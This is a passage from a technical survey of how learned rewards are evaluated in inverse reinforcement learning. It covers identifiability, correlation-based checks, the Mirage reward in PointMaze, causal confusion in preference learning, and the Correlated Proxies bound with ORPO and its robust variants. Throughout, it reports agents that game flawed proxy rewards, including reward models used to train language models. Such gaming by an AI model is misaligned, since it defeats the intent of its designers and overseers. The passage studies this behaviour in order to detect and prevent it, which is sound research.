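The behaviour of an expert that always takes an optimal action shows which actions are best but not how much worse the others are. Skalse and Abate show that, except in trivial environments, this information is not enough to recover the ranking of all policies.

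The ambiguity can become harmful when the transition probabilities or the discount factor changes. If the chance of a red light falls to 40%, the first button reward still averages 1 but the second averages −0.8. Shaping is safe when the transition probabilities change, but not when the discount factor does. With γ = 0.2, going to Y is still optimal under reward A, while under C the best policy is to go to X and stay there. Skalse and Abate prove that the problem arises whatever policy the expert follows. If actions affect what happens next, then after a change in the discount factor, some pairs of rewards that fit the policy equally well differ by the maximum their measure allows, or by an amount arbitrarily close to it. The same is true for a change in the transition probabilities, even in a single state, if rewards can depend on the next state.

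These changes can also help identify the reward. Cao and colleagues prove that observing two entropy-regularised experts with the same reward but different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, can identify that reward up to a constant. In the two-state example, an expert with γ = 0.2 would go to Y 73% of the time under A but 45% under C. But the result assumes that both policies are known exactly. If the two settings are too similar, small errors in estimated policies can cause large errors in the inferred reward.

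### Compatibility in place of identity

Since one set of demonstrations can't identify the true reward, some researchers instead try to estimate the *feasible set*, which contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. It includes A, B, C and the zero reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an algorithm must query the expert at least as many times as there are states to estimate this set reliably, even when rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The set is also infinite, so no algorithm could list all its members.

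Their alternative is to take one candidate reward r at a time and measure how far the expert falls short of optimal under it:

$$\bar{C}(r) = J^*(r) - J^{E}(r)$$

Here J\*(r) is the highest expected return possible under r, and Jᴱ(r) is the expert's. A value of 0 means r is in the feasible set. In the paper's example, the expert can eat a muffin, a cake or a soup, and chooses the muffin. A reward of 0.99 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup is not in the feasible set, but it misses by only 0.01. A reward of 0 for the muffin, 1 for the cake and 0 for the soup misses by 1.

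Swapping the cake and the soup in the first reward leaves its score at 0.01, which is reasonable because the expert revealed nothing about how the two compare. But the original and swapped rewards have a correlation of about −0.5, so two rewards can fit the evidence equally well and still correlate negatively.

Compatibility doesn't require the true reward, so researchers can use it on human demonstrations. But it measures only how well the reward fits the expert. The zero reward gets a perfect score, and multiplying a bad reward by 0.001 makes its score a thousand times better. A good score also doesn't guarantee low regret. For example, an agent that maximises the first reward eats the cake, which the expert may have had a strong reason to avoid.

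### When state-only rewards help

A common way to reduce the ambiguity is to allow only rewards that depend on the state. This usually rules out shaping, because the shaping term depends on the states before and after a step, but rewards other than the true one can still remain.

If the expert always acts optimally, the restriction isn't enough to identify the true reward. The true, zero and swapped rewards in the corridor all depend only on the cell where a step ends, and all three fit the demonstrations.

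Demonstrations from an entropy-regularised expert can identify the reward more fully, under conditions that Cao and colleagues give. Two states are linked if the agent can reach either one in a single step from the same state, or if a chain of such links connects them. When actions have deterministic outcomes, the demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. When outcomes are random, they do so if each state offers enough sufficiently different actions. Fu, Luo and Levine had earlier given a similar condition for AIRL, but Cao and colleagues found it imprecise about which actions the agent needs and, on some readings, insufficient. For example, if there is only one action, all the states may be linked, but the expert's behaviour still reveals nothing about the reward.

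A delivery robot that alternates between pick-up states and drop-off states fails the condition, because it can never reach both kinds of state in one step from the same place. If we add 10 to the reward in every pick-up state and subtract 10/γ in every drop-off state, the changes cancel over each round trip, so the robot's behaviour stays the same. The original and changed rewards are both state-only, and larger numbers would change the correlation further.

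The true reward also has to be the type the method assumes. The two-state environment meets the linking condition, because the agent can reach both X and Y from X. Cao and colleagues define a state-only reward as one that depends on the state where a step starts. Apart from added constants, B is the only shaped version of A that fits this definition. So if the experimenter wrote the true reward as a reward for arriving in Y, a method restricted to state-only rewards will learn B. The restriction removes the ambiguity, and B produces the right behaviour in any environment with the same discount factor, but its correlation with the true reward is 0.

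## High correlation and a failed policy: the Mirage reward in PointMaze

In the two-state example, reward B had a correlation of 0 with the true reward and still produced the right behaviour. It is more dangerous when a reward correlates highly with the true reward but produces the wrong behaviour, because a researcher who sees a coefficient of 0.99 has little reason to look further. A single wrong value in the reward can cause this.

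### One wrong value among many

Suppose an agent chooses once among n options with true rewards 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1. The learned reward is correct for every option except the worst, which gets n instead of 0. If the agent maximises the learned reward, it picks the worst option, so its regret is n − 1, the largest possible.

To find the correlation, count each option once. The true rewards run from 0 to n − 1 and the learned ones from 1 to n, so both have the same variance, σ² = (n² − 1)/12. For two lists with equal variance, the Pearson formula simplifies to

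$$\rho = 1 - \frac{\sum_i d_i^2}{2n\sigma^2}$$

where dᵢ is the gap between the two rewards of option i after we subtract each list's mean. The means differ by 1, so the gap is n − 1 for the worst option and −1 for each of the others. The squares add up to (n − 1)² + (n − 1) = n(n − 1), which gives

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

The correlation is 0.94 for 100 options and 0.994 for 1,000. With enough options, it exceeds any threshold below 1, which proves that a high correlation is not sufficient. Rank correlation doesn't help, because both lists are already consecutive whole numbers, so Spearman's coefficient is the same. Checking pairs of options doesn't help either, because with 1,000 options the learned reward orders 99.8% of pairs correctly.

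The same arithmetic applies more widely. If a learned reward is too high by e at one step and correct everywhere else, and that step makes up a small fraction p of the samples, then

$$1 - \rho \approx \frac{p\,e^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where σ is now the standard deviation of the true reward over the samples. An error of five standard deviations at one step in 10,000 leaves the coefficient at about 0.999. But an agent trained on the learned reward will search for that step, and if it can repeat the step, it may do little else.

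### The PointMaze test

Gleave and colleagues constructed an example of this kind of failure in PointMaze, a simulation in which an agent steers a point mass around a wall to reach a goal. Their Mirage reward equals the true reward except near one "mirage" state, where it is higher than at the goal. The mirage is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall, so an agent that acts at random rarely reaches it. The expert is even less likely to, because the mirage is far from the best route to the goal.

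Gleave and colleagues compared Mirage with rewards learned from data. Regress is a neural network fitted directly to values of the true reward. Pref is a network trained on comparisons between short stretches of behaviour, where the better stretch is the one that scores higher under the true reward. They also included two rewards learned with AIRL, both of which produced poor policies. They trained policies from scratch on each reward, with nine random seeds, and scored them under the true reward.

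They also compared each reward with the true one over episodes from five different sources. The paper gives Pearson distances between episode returns, which convert to correlations through ρ = 1 − 2D²:

| Source of the episodes | Regress | Pref | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert | 0.98 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Mixture of random and expert | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Random policy confined to a small square | −0.31 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
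| Policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal | 0.58 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| **True return after retraining** | **−5.47** | **−5.57** | **−30.4** |

Policies trained on the true reward scored −5.19. Those trained on Regress and Pref did nearly as well, while those trained on Mirage did far worse. Mirage also failed in a second maze with the wall in a different place, scoring −29.1 compared with −6.59 for the true reward.

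On expert episodes, correlation ranks the three rewards in almost the reverse of the correct order. Mirage correlates perfectly because the expert never goes near the one place where Mirage is wrong. Pref's correlation is only 0.74, probably because the expert's episodes are so similar to each other. If we treat Pref's errors as random noise, 0.74 means the noise is about 0.9 times as large as the spread in the expert's true returns. The same noise in a set of episodes with ten times the spread would give a correlation of 0.996.

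On random episodes all three coefficients are above 0.997. Mirage has the lowest, but the differences are in the third decimal place, and it took 131,072 episodes to measure them. A test with a few dozen episodes could easily have included no visits to the mirage.

The mixture switches between the random policy and the expert, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. The expert often gets it around the wall and the random policy then leads it away from the goal, so it reaches the mirage often enough to lower the coefficient. EPIC, which removes shaping first, also misses Mirage on expert data and detects it on the mixture. Even so, 0.94 looks like a success because it is higher than any correlation IQ-MPC or IQ-Learn achieved in the IQ-MPC paper, although those tests used different tasks and samples.

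In slides about the work, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues give the rule that narrow coverage overestimates similarity and broad coverage underestimates it. Narrow coverage did overestimate Mirage's similarity to the true reward, but it can also cause the opposite error. In the confined test, where the agent moved within a square 0.09 units wide, 0.5 units from the goal, Regress had a correlation of −0.31 with the true reward. Yet policies trained on Regress are almost as good as policies trained on the true reward.

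Gleave and colleagues point out that any test that treats the reward as a black box, including retraining, can only detect errors on the steps that occur during the test. Retraining has an advantage here because the agent is trained to reach states with a high learned reward, so it found the mirage even though nobody had specified its location.

### Learned rewards with the same fault

Because Gleave and colleagues designed Mirage to make their measures fail, it doesn't show how often a learning method would produce such a reward. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) found in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that ordinary training can produce one. They studied three simulated tasks: moving the tip of an arm to a target (Reacher), bringing a spoonful of food to a person's mouth (Feeding) and scratching an itch on a person's arm (Itch Scratching).

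For each task, they collected 324 episodes from an expert policy with different amounts of added randomness. In each pair of episodes, they labeled the one with the higher true reward as better, which gave 52,326 comparisons. They trained a neural network on these comparisons to predict which of two episodes is better, then trained policies on the network's reward for a million steps.

| Task | New pairs ordered correctly | True return: learned reward / true reward | Success rate: learned reward / true reward |
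|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

These accuracies can be converted to rank correlations. The test used all 1,770 pairs from 60 new episodes. Kendall's coefficient, an alternative to Spearman's, is the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. If no two returns were equal, Kendall's coefficient ranged from 0.86 to 0.95.

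In all three tasks, the failed policy had a higher return under the learned reward than the good policy did (277 versus 124 on Feeding, for instance), so poor training of the policies can't explain the failures.

The errors came from patterns that held in the 324 episodes but not elsewhere. In nearly all the Feeding episodes, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a smaller distance. The difference keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the trained robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. In Reacher, fast rotation was slightly correlated with high reward in the data, and the trained arm folded up and spun far faster than in any training episode.

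Tien and colleagues also used EPIC to compare learned and true rewards. For one large network, the correlation after removing shaping was 0.91 on the data it learned from but 0 on the steps the agent took while training on its reward. A smaller network had a slightly lower correlation on the original data (0.89) but a higher one on the agent's steps (0.28). Errors in the preference labels, like the larger network, moved the learned reward closer to the truth on the original data and further from it on the agent's steps.

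Two of Tien and colleagues' results are more favourable to comparing rewards directly. When they hid the food from the network in Feeding, the correlation was already only 0.06 on the original data, compared with 0.95 for a network given all the information. The respective policies succeeded 4% and 97% of the time, so the low correlation correctly indicated a bad reward. On Half-Cheetah, where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the network trained on the most data correctly gave the good policy a higher reward. The researchers attribute the poor result there to the policy training.

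A policy can also improve at its task while it learns to exploit an error in its reward. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu et al., 2026) studied Robometer, a model that scores a robot's performance from camera images and a written instruction. The robot had to open the middle drawer. Robometer scored a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Training on its scores raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points but also raised the rate of opening the wrong drawer by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's measure of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by 1.6 points, which is within the margin of error.

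The 85% hides the problem because it averages over two kinds of failure. In about five in six of its failures, the initial policy achieved little, and Robometer gave these attempts low scores, so it could easily tell them from successes. When the policy failed by opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time, barely better than chance.

Their explanation also predicts when this will happen. The training method penalises large departures from the initial policy. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty multiplies the initial probability of each outcome by the exponential of its scaled reward and rescales the results to sum to 1. An outcome therefore becomes more common if it scores well above the outcomes it can replace, even if it scores no higher than a success. Luo and colleagues used this rule to predict which of three arrangements of objects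 in a block-stacking task would lead the robot to stack the wrong object. After training, it did so 69% of the time in the predicted arrangement, up from 20%, and the error did not become more common in the other two.

The damage also depends on how thoroughly the agent searches. In the example with 1,000 options, an agent that draws 10 at random and picks the one with the highest learned reward will draw the worst option only 1% of the time, so its average true reward is about 900. Choosing at random would give about 500, and comparing all 1,000 options would give 0.

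Evidence from language models is consistent with this. *RewardBench 2* (2025) is a benchmark that measures the accuracy of reward models, which score a language model's responses. Accuracy on the benchmark strongly predicts performance in best-of-N sampling, where a system generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. But *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) found that this accuracy correlated negatively with how much a reward model improved the language model trained with it. Accuracy on examples from the training data was a better predictor. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, likewise concludes that a reward model must be reliable in the regions that optimisation will reach, which accuracy on existing comparisons can't establish.

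### A perfect correlation when episodes can end

A learned reward can fail even if its correlation with the true reward is exactly 1 over every possible step. In the earlier maze, adding 2 to every reward made the agent stay inside forever. A large bonus for finishing doesn't necessarily prevent this failure.

Suppose each ordinary step has a reward of −1, the step into the goal has a reward of +10 and ends the episode, and γ = 0.99. For an agent next to the goal, entering is worth 10 and wandering forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.99) = −100. After we add 2 to every reward, entering is worth 12 and wandering is worth 100. The agent therefore stays out of the goal, which lowers its true return by 110. Adding any constant above about 1.11 has the same effect.

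Comparing episode totals could reveal this error. An episode that reaches the goal in T steps has a true total of 11 − T and a shifted total of 11 + T. Across successful episodes of different lengths, the correlation between these totals is −1, even though the correlation over individual steps is 1. On Hopper, however, the episode totals for the constant reward correlated perfectly with the true totals, so comparing them did not reveal the problem.

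The offset matters because the agent earns nothing after the episode ends. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) describes this using an absorbing state, which the agent enters at the end and never leaves. Most methods implicitly give this state a reward of 0. If we also add 2 to the reward at every step there, entering the goal is worth 12 + 198 = 210. That is 110 more than wandering, the same difference as under the true reward.

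Inverse reinforcement learning often leaves the reward's constant offset undetermined. *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Luo and Levine, 2017) proves that under certain conditions AIRL recovers the true reward up to a constant. That constant doesn't change the optimal policy in the endless tasks that the theory assumes. In a task that can end, however, a reward that differs from the true one only by a constant could have a correlation of 1 with it and still train an agent to avoid the goal.

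In GAIL, the formula determines the sign of the reward, regardless of the demonstrations. The common version, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it rewards the agent for keeping the episode going. Kostrikov and colleagues illustrate this with two ordinary states and a goal. The expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy goes from state 2 back to state 1 once before finishing. A fully trained classifier would give a reward of 0.69 for moving from state 1 to state 2, 1.10 for entering the goal and 0 for going back. With γ = 0.99, the expert's return is 1.78, but the other policy's is 2.44 because it collects the first reward twice.

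They also trained an agent on Hopper with the classifier's output fixed at 0.5 for every step, which makes the reward a positive constant. The agent reached a true return of around 1,000, about a third of the expert's and close to what a robot would earn by standing still. It never saw a demonstration, but it did better than an agent trained to copy the expert's actions directly.

Kostrikov and colleagues tested the same formula, the usual GAIL reward, on tasks that a simulated robot arm had to finish quickly. They gave the arm 600 human demonstrations of reaching for a block or pushing one block next to another, but it did not learn to imitate them. It did learn when the method could also learn a reward for the absorbing state. An alternative formula, log D, is always negative and has the opposite bias, encouraging the agent to end the episode early.

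*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) includes two small tasks designed to isolate this bias. In both, the agent can move back and forth between two states for up to ten steps or end the episode early. Every step has a reward of +1 in one task and −1 in the other. Two implementations of GAIL matched the expert in the first task and did worse than random in the second. A third implementation showed the opposite pattern. Correlation over steps can't distinguish these cases because it is undefined when the true reward is constant.

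For this reason, the documentation for imitation, an open-source library of reward-learning and imitation algorithms, recommends testing only on episodes of fixed length. It notes that an agent can solve CartPole with a learned reward that merely has the right sign. CartPole is one of the two tasks on which IQ-Learn's reward had a correlation of 0.99. By default, the library stops with an error if someone tries to train GAIL or AIRL on episodes of varying length.

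Adding a constant to the reward can also have a large effect outside imitation learning. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025), an agent learned to adjust a setting of a genetic algorithm, and adding a positive constant to its reward made it fail completely on problems above size 50. The paper uses such constants to change how the agent explores, so the failure may be due to poor exploration rather than a change in the optimal policy.

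Learning a reward for the absorbing state removes much of the bias, but according to *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), it can hinder learning when an episode can end in several ways and only some of them complete the task. Proper potential shaping can also correct the offset, which in the example above would mean adding 200 to the step into the goal. But according to *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), large shaping rewards at terminal states can distort exploration, drawing the agent towards any state that ends the episode or driving it away from all of them.

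### When a correlation of 1 is enough

A correlation of exactly 1 over every possible step guarantees zero regret in an endless discounted task or when every episode lasts the same number of steps, because a constant offset between the two rewards then adds the same amount to every return. When episodes vary in length, the guarantee still holds if the offset is 0. A researcher who knows the true reward can check the offset by fitting a straight line to the two sets of rewards and reading the intercept, which the correlation coefficient leaves out.

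The learned and true rewards also rank all policies identically if the learned return equals λG + c for every possible episode, where λ is positive and both returns use the agent's discount factor. This holds even if episodes vary in length. Mirage's correlation of 1.00 on expert episodes doesn't meet this condition, because episodes that visit the mirage are possible and the expert's data contained none.

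## What correlation does guarantee: traffic, pandemic and glucose control

Correlation with the true reward limits how bad a policy can be if the policy takes roughly the same steps as those used to calculate the correlation, though a correlation below 1 doesn't rule out a bad policy. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) proved such a bound in *Correlated Proxies*. It applies to any proxy, meaning any reward that stands in for the true one, whether a person wrote it by hand or a method learned it from demonstrations or ratings.

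### Correlation on a base policy's steps

The definition starts from a *base policy*, which represents the ordinary behaviour a designer has in mind, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. A proxy is *r-correlated* if its Pearson correlation with the true reward is r, with r above 0, over the steps that the base policy takes (the coverage distribution). Outside those steps, the two rewards can differ by any amount.

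*Reward hacking* occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns a lower true return than the base policy. Requiring a positive r excludes rewards that were never reasonable proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. The base policy sets the threshold because the designer could have used it instead of optimising the proxy. This standard is more lenient than regret, because an agent can beat a poor base policy and still fall far short of the best possible return.

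The earlier *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) set a much stricter standard. As Laidlaw and colleagues describe its definition, a proxy is safe from hacking only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. The paper concluded that rewards from inverse reinforcement learning are perhaps best used to help train a policy, and that agents should not treat them as the goal. It added that its conservative definitions weaken this conclusion.

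A learned reward can be r-correlated with the true reward simply by predicting it accurately. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the learned reward's mean squared error over the base policy's steps is at most a fraction ε of the true reward's variance, then r is at least 1 − ε. For example, an error of 10% of the variance means a correlation of at least 0.9.

They tested the definition on five tasks with flawed proxies. In the traffic task, a program controls a few of the cars on a highway and its on-ramp. The true reward favours short commutes, while the proxy is the average speed of all the cars. The base policy imitates a standard model of human driving.

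In the pandemic task, the agent sets the level of lockdown restrictions for a simulated population. The proxy omits the political damage some decisions cause, and the base policy imitates a mix of hand-written strategies and strategies governments used against COVID-19. In the glucose task, the agent gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes. The true reward measures the risk to the patient's health, but the proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. The base policy imitates a conventional insulin controller.

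The fourth task trains a language model on the scores of a small reward model, with a larger reward model serving as the true reward. The fifth is a gridworld where a robot waters tomatoes. The robot gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered.

In all five tasks, the proxy correlated with the true reward over the base policy's steps. Training on the proxy alone broke the correlation and made the true reward lower than the base policy's. In the traffic task, a car controlled by the program stopped on the on-ramp and stayed there. Highway traffic no longer had to make room for merging cars, so the average speed rose, but the cars stuck on the ramp never arrived. Human drivers rarely do this, so the base policy's steps contained almost no evidence about how the proxy would score it.

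### Deriving the bound

The bound depends on how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. A policy's *occupancy measure* μ(s, a) is the share of its steps in which it is in state s and takes action a, with later steps discounted. The shares add up to 1. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence compares the new policy's occupancy measure with the base policy's:

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a} \frac{\big(\mu_{\text{new}}(s,a) - \mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)\big)^2}{\mu_{\text{base}}(s,a)}$$

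The divergence is 0 if the two policies are identical, and it grows quickly when the new policy often takes steps that the base policy rarely takes. If a step makes up 10% of the new policy's steps and 1% of the base policy's, it adds 0.81 to the divergence. If it made up only 0.01% of the base policy's steps, it would add about 100. If the base policy never took it, the divergence would be infinite.

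Now standardise both rewards by subtracting their means over the base policy's steps and dividing by their standard deviations. Call the results Z for the true reward and Z̃ for the proxy. Since their correlation is r, we can split the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a residual U:

$$\tilde Z = r\,Z + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U$$

Over the base policy's steps, U has a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and no correlation with Z. Next, average both sides over the new policy's steps. The average of Z is the gain in true reward over the base policy, measured in standard deviations. Call it G, and call the corresponding proxy gain G̃. Rearranging gives

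$$G = \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U]\Big)$$

The proxy gain is misleading to the extent that it comes from the residual. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this contribution. Because U averages 0 under the base policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}[U] = \sum_{s,a} \big(\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}\;U\big)\,\frac{\mu_{\text{new}} - \mu_{\text{base}}}{\sqrt{\mu_{\text{base}}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2}$$

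The squares of the first factor add up to the variance of U, which is 1, and the squares of the second add up to χ². Substituting this limit gives the main theorem in *Correlated Proxies*:

$$G \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\Big(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big)$$

Suppose r is 0.9 and the new policy gains 2 standard deviations of proxy reward. Applying the same inequality to the proxy shows that G̃ cannot exceed √χ², so χ² must be at least 4. At χ² = 4, the true gain is at least 1.25 standard deviations. At χ² = 25, the bound is −0.20, so the new policy could be worse than the base policy. The guaranteed gain falls to zero at a χ² of about 21. That threshold would be about 201 with r = 0.99 and only 5.3 with r = 0.5.

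The theorem also applies to the earlier example with 1,000 options, where the learned reward wrongly rated the worst option highest and r was 0.994. A base policy that chooses at random gets an average true reward of about 500. An agent that draws 10 options and picks the one with the highest learned reward has a χ² of about 4.3. The theorem guarantees it an average true reward of about 845, and it actually gets about 900. An agent that picks the option with the highest learned reward from all 1,000 has a χ² of 999. The theorem guarantees it only −1.5, which is below the true reward of every option, and it actually gets 0.

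The coefficient is the same for both agents. It is informative near the data it was computed from and becomes less so as optimisation moves the policy away. Applying the bound requires knowing both the coefficient and how far the trained policy departs from those data. For Mirage, the expert's steps give no bound, because the expert never visits the mirage and χ² is infinite for any policy that does.

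In inverse reinforcement learning, the expert is a natural base policy. The expert is usually close to optimal under the learned reward, so a new policy can score only slightly higher on that reward, and the bound mainly limits how much true reward the new policy can lose. If the new policy only matches the expert's return under the learned reward, with r = 0.99 and χ² = 1, it loses at most 0.14 standard deviations of true reward. Laidlaw and colleagues add that when the base policy is close to optimal under the true reward, the bound also limits how far the new policy falls short of the best possible true return.

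A low correlation does not imply high regret. Reward B in the two-state example had a correlation of 0 with the true reward, so the theorem offers no guarantee for it, even though its regret is zero. The theorem assumes that tasks never end. To apply it to the maze where we added 2 to every reward, we have to include the absorbing state, whose reward stays at 0. The correlation between the original and shifted rewards is then below 1.

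### Penalising distance from the base policy

The bound suggests training the policy to maximise the proxy return minus a penalty of λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − r²) and σ is the proxy's standard deviation over the base policy's steps. The weaker the correlation, the larger the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues call their algorithm occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). It estimates the divergence by training a classifier to distinguish the new policy's steps from the base policy's, much as GAIL trains one to distinguish a policy's steps from an expert's.

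Developers of language models commonly use a different penalty, based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two policies' action probabilities. KL penalises steps that are rare under the base policy much less than χ² does. Comparing action probabilities is enough when a model gives one response to one prompt, because it is then equivalent to comparing occupancy measures. In longer tasks, small differences in action can add up. In the glucose task, one policy gave slightly less insulin than the base policy. Its action probabilities stayed close to the base policy's, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a penalty on action probabilities cannot, in general, guarantee an improvement in true reward.

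The table gives the median true reward over five runs of each task, with each penalty at the strength that worked best.

| Task | Base policy | Proxy alone | Action penalty (KL) | Occupancy penalty (χ²) | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
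| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomato gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The occupancy penalty improved on the base policy in every task. It achieved 86% of the improvement from training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. For the language model, where the two kinds of comparison are equivalent, the advantage of χ² over KL was mostly reliability. An automated judge preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 52% to 54% of the time in every χ² run, but only 12% of the time in one of the five KL runs.

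These results depend on choosing the penalty strength by its effect on the true reward, which a designer with only a proxy could not do. In the traffic task, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave a true reward of about −54,000, almost as bad as no penalty. The best strength in the traffic, glucose and gridworld tasks was 0.2σ, the theoretical value for r = 0.98. If the actual correlations were lower than 0.98, the most successful policies had a weaker penalty than the guarantee requires.

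A strong penalty wasn't always safe either. In theory, a strength of σ is enough for any positive correlation, but in the glucose task it produced a true reward of about −113,000, below the base policy's −72,600. The theorem assumes the exact divergence and a policy that maximises the penalised return, but the algorithm only approximates both.

### Training against the worst possible true reward

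Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) tightened the bound in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*. They worked out which true reward, of all those with a given correlation with the proxy, would be worst for a particular policy.

We can obtain their result by splitting the true reward instead of the proxy, as Z = rZ̃ + √(1 − r²)V. Since Z̃ and V are uncorrelated over the base policy's steps, the squares of their averages over the new policy's steps can add up to at most χ². The proxy gain uses up G̃² of this, which leaves χ² − G̃² for V. The true gain is therefore at least

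$$G \;\ge\; r\,\tilde G - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \tilde G^2}$$

For r = 0.9 and a proxy gain of 2, the two bounds compare as follows:

| χ² | Bound from Laidlaw and colleagues | Bound from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.25 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 21 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 25 | −0.20 | −0.20 |
| 100 | −2.62 | −2.47 |

The newer bound guarantees a larger gain near the base policy. But both bounds reach zero at χ² = G̃²/(1 − r²), so the newer one does not extend the range over which an improvement is certain. For the agent that compares all 1,000 options, the newer bound gives a true reward of exactly 0, which is what the agent gets, so no true reward function with the same mean, spread and correlation could have made its choice worse.

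Liu and colleagues trained policies to maximise this worst case and compared them with ORPO in their own runs of the same five tasks. The worst case improved from about −19,600 standard deviations to −268 in the traffic task, and from −27.5 to −1.7 in the glucose task. The true reward changed less consistently, and was lower than ORPO's in the traffic task (−750 against −666) but slightly higher in the glucose task. In the pandemic task, the new method scored −11.01, the base policy −12.01 and ORPO −12.84. ORPO did worse than the base policy, so it hacked the proxy despite its penalty.

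A policy that copied the base policy exactly would have a worst case of 0. The new method's worst case was negative in all five tasks, so none of its policies was guaranteed to beat the base policy, although all five did. A second version of the method considers only true rewards that are weighted sums of known features, as Abbeel and Ng did. Within that narrower set, its worst cases were positive, at 0.20 in the traffic task and 0.65 in the pandemic task. They fell to −0.12 and −0.17 when the evaluation used the features of the true reward, some of which were missing from training.

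The method also needs a value for r. For each task, Liu and colleagues tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result, choosing 0.3 for traffic, 0.7 for pandemic and 0.9 for glucose. These are settings of the algorithm, not measured correlations, and the results are sensitive to them. Liu and colleagues report results for nine values of r, from 0.1 to 0.9, on each of the four tasks other than the language model. Only 13 of these 36 policies beat the base policy on the true reward.

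In the glucose task, every setting of r from 0.1 to 0.6 did worse than the base policy. Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results at low settings to excessive caution, which in theory should be the only effect of setting r too low. But a perfectly cautious agent would copy the base policy and match its score, so imperfect training probably contributed too.

A designer who can learn the true reward for some of the base policy's steps could estimate r from them. Liu and colleagues suggest using the lower end of a confidence interval computed with Fisher's z-transformation, a standard method for correlations. With 100 independent steps and a sample correlation of 0.9, the 95% interval runs from about 0.85 to 0.93. At the lower end, a proxy gain of 2 standard deviations guarantees an improvement in true reward only up to a χ² of about 15, compared with 21 at a correlation of 0.9. Steps from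 the same episode tend to resemble each other, so in practice the interval would usually be wider.

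## Correlation after removing shaping: EPIC, DARD and STARC

Reward B in the two-state example is the true reward with potential shaping added, yet its correlation with the true reward is 0. One remedy is to remove the shaping from both rewards before correlating them. Gleave and colleagues proposed such a measure, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in 2020. Two later measures, DARD and STARC, are meant to correct faults in EPIC.

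### How EPIC removes shaping

EPIC converts each reward to a canonical form, which is the same for every shaped version of that reward:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(s',A,S')] - \mathbb{E}[R(s,A,S')] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[R(S,A,S')]$$

Here A is a random action, and S and S′ are drawn independently from the same distribution over states. So 𝔼[R(s, A, S′)] is the average reward for taking a random action in s and landing in a random state.

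Suppose R contains a shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The average reward for leaving s then contains −Φ(s), so subtracting it cancels the −Φ(s) in R. The average reward for leaving s′ contains −Φ(s′), so adding γ times it cancels the γΦ(s′). Both averages also contain the mean potential of a random next state, and the last term cancels these contributions.

The EPIC distance is the Pearson distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), between the two canonical forms over a coverage distribution. A correlation of 0 gives a distance of about 0.71.

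In the two-state example, γ is 0.5, reward A is 1 for every step that ends in Y, and reward B is 2 for every step that starts in Y. With uniform draws, the average reward under B is 0 for leaving X, 2 for leaving Y and 1 overall, which gives:

| Step | Reward B | Plus 0.5 × average for leaving s′ | Minus average for leaving s | Minus 0.5 × overall average | Canonical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
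| X to X | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| X to Y | 0 | +1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y to X | 2 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Y to Y | 2 | +1 | −2 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

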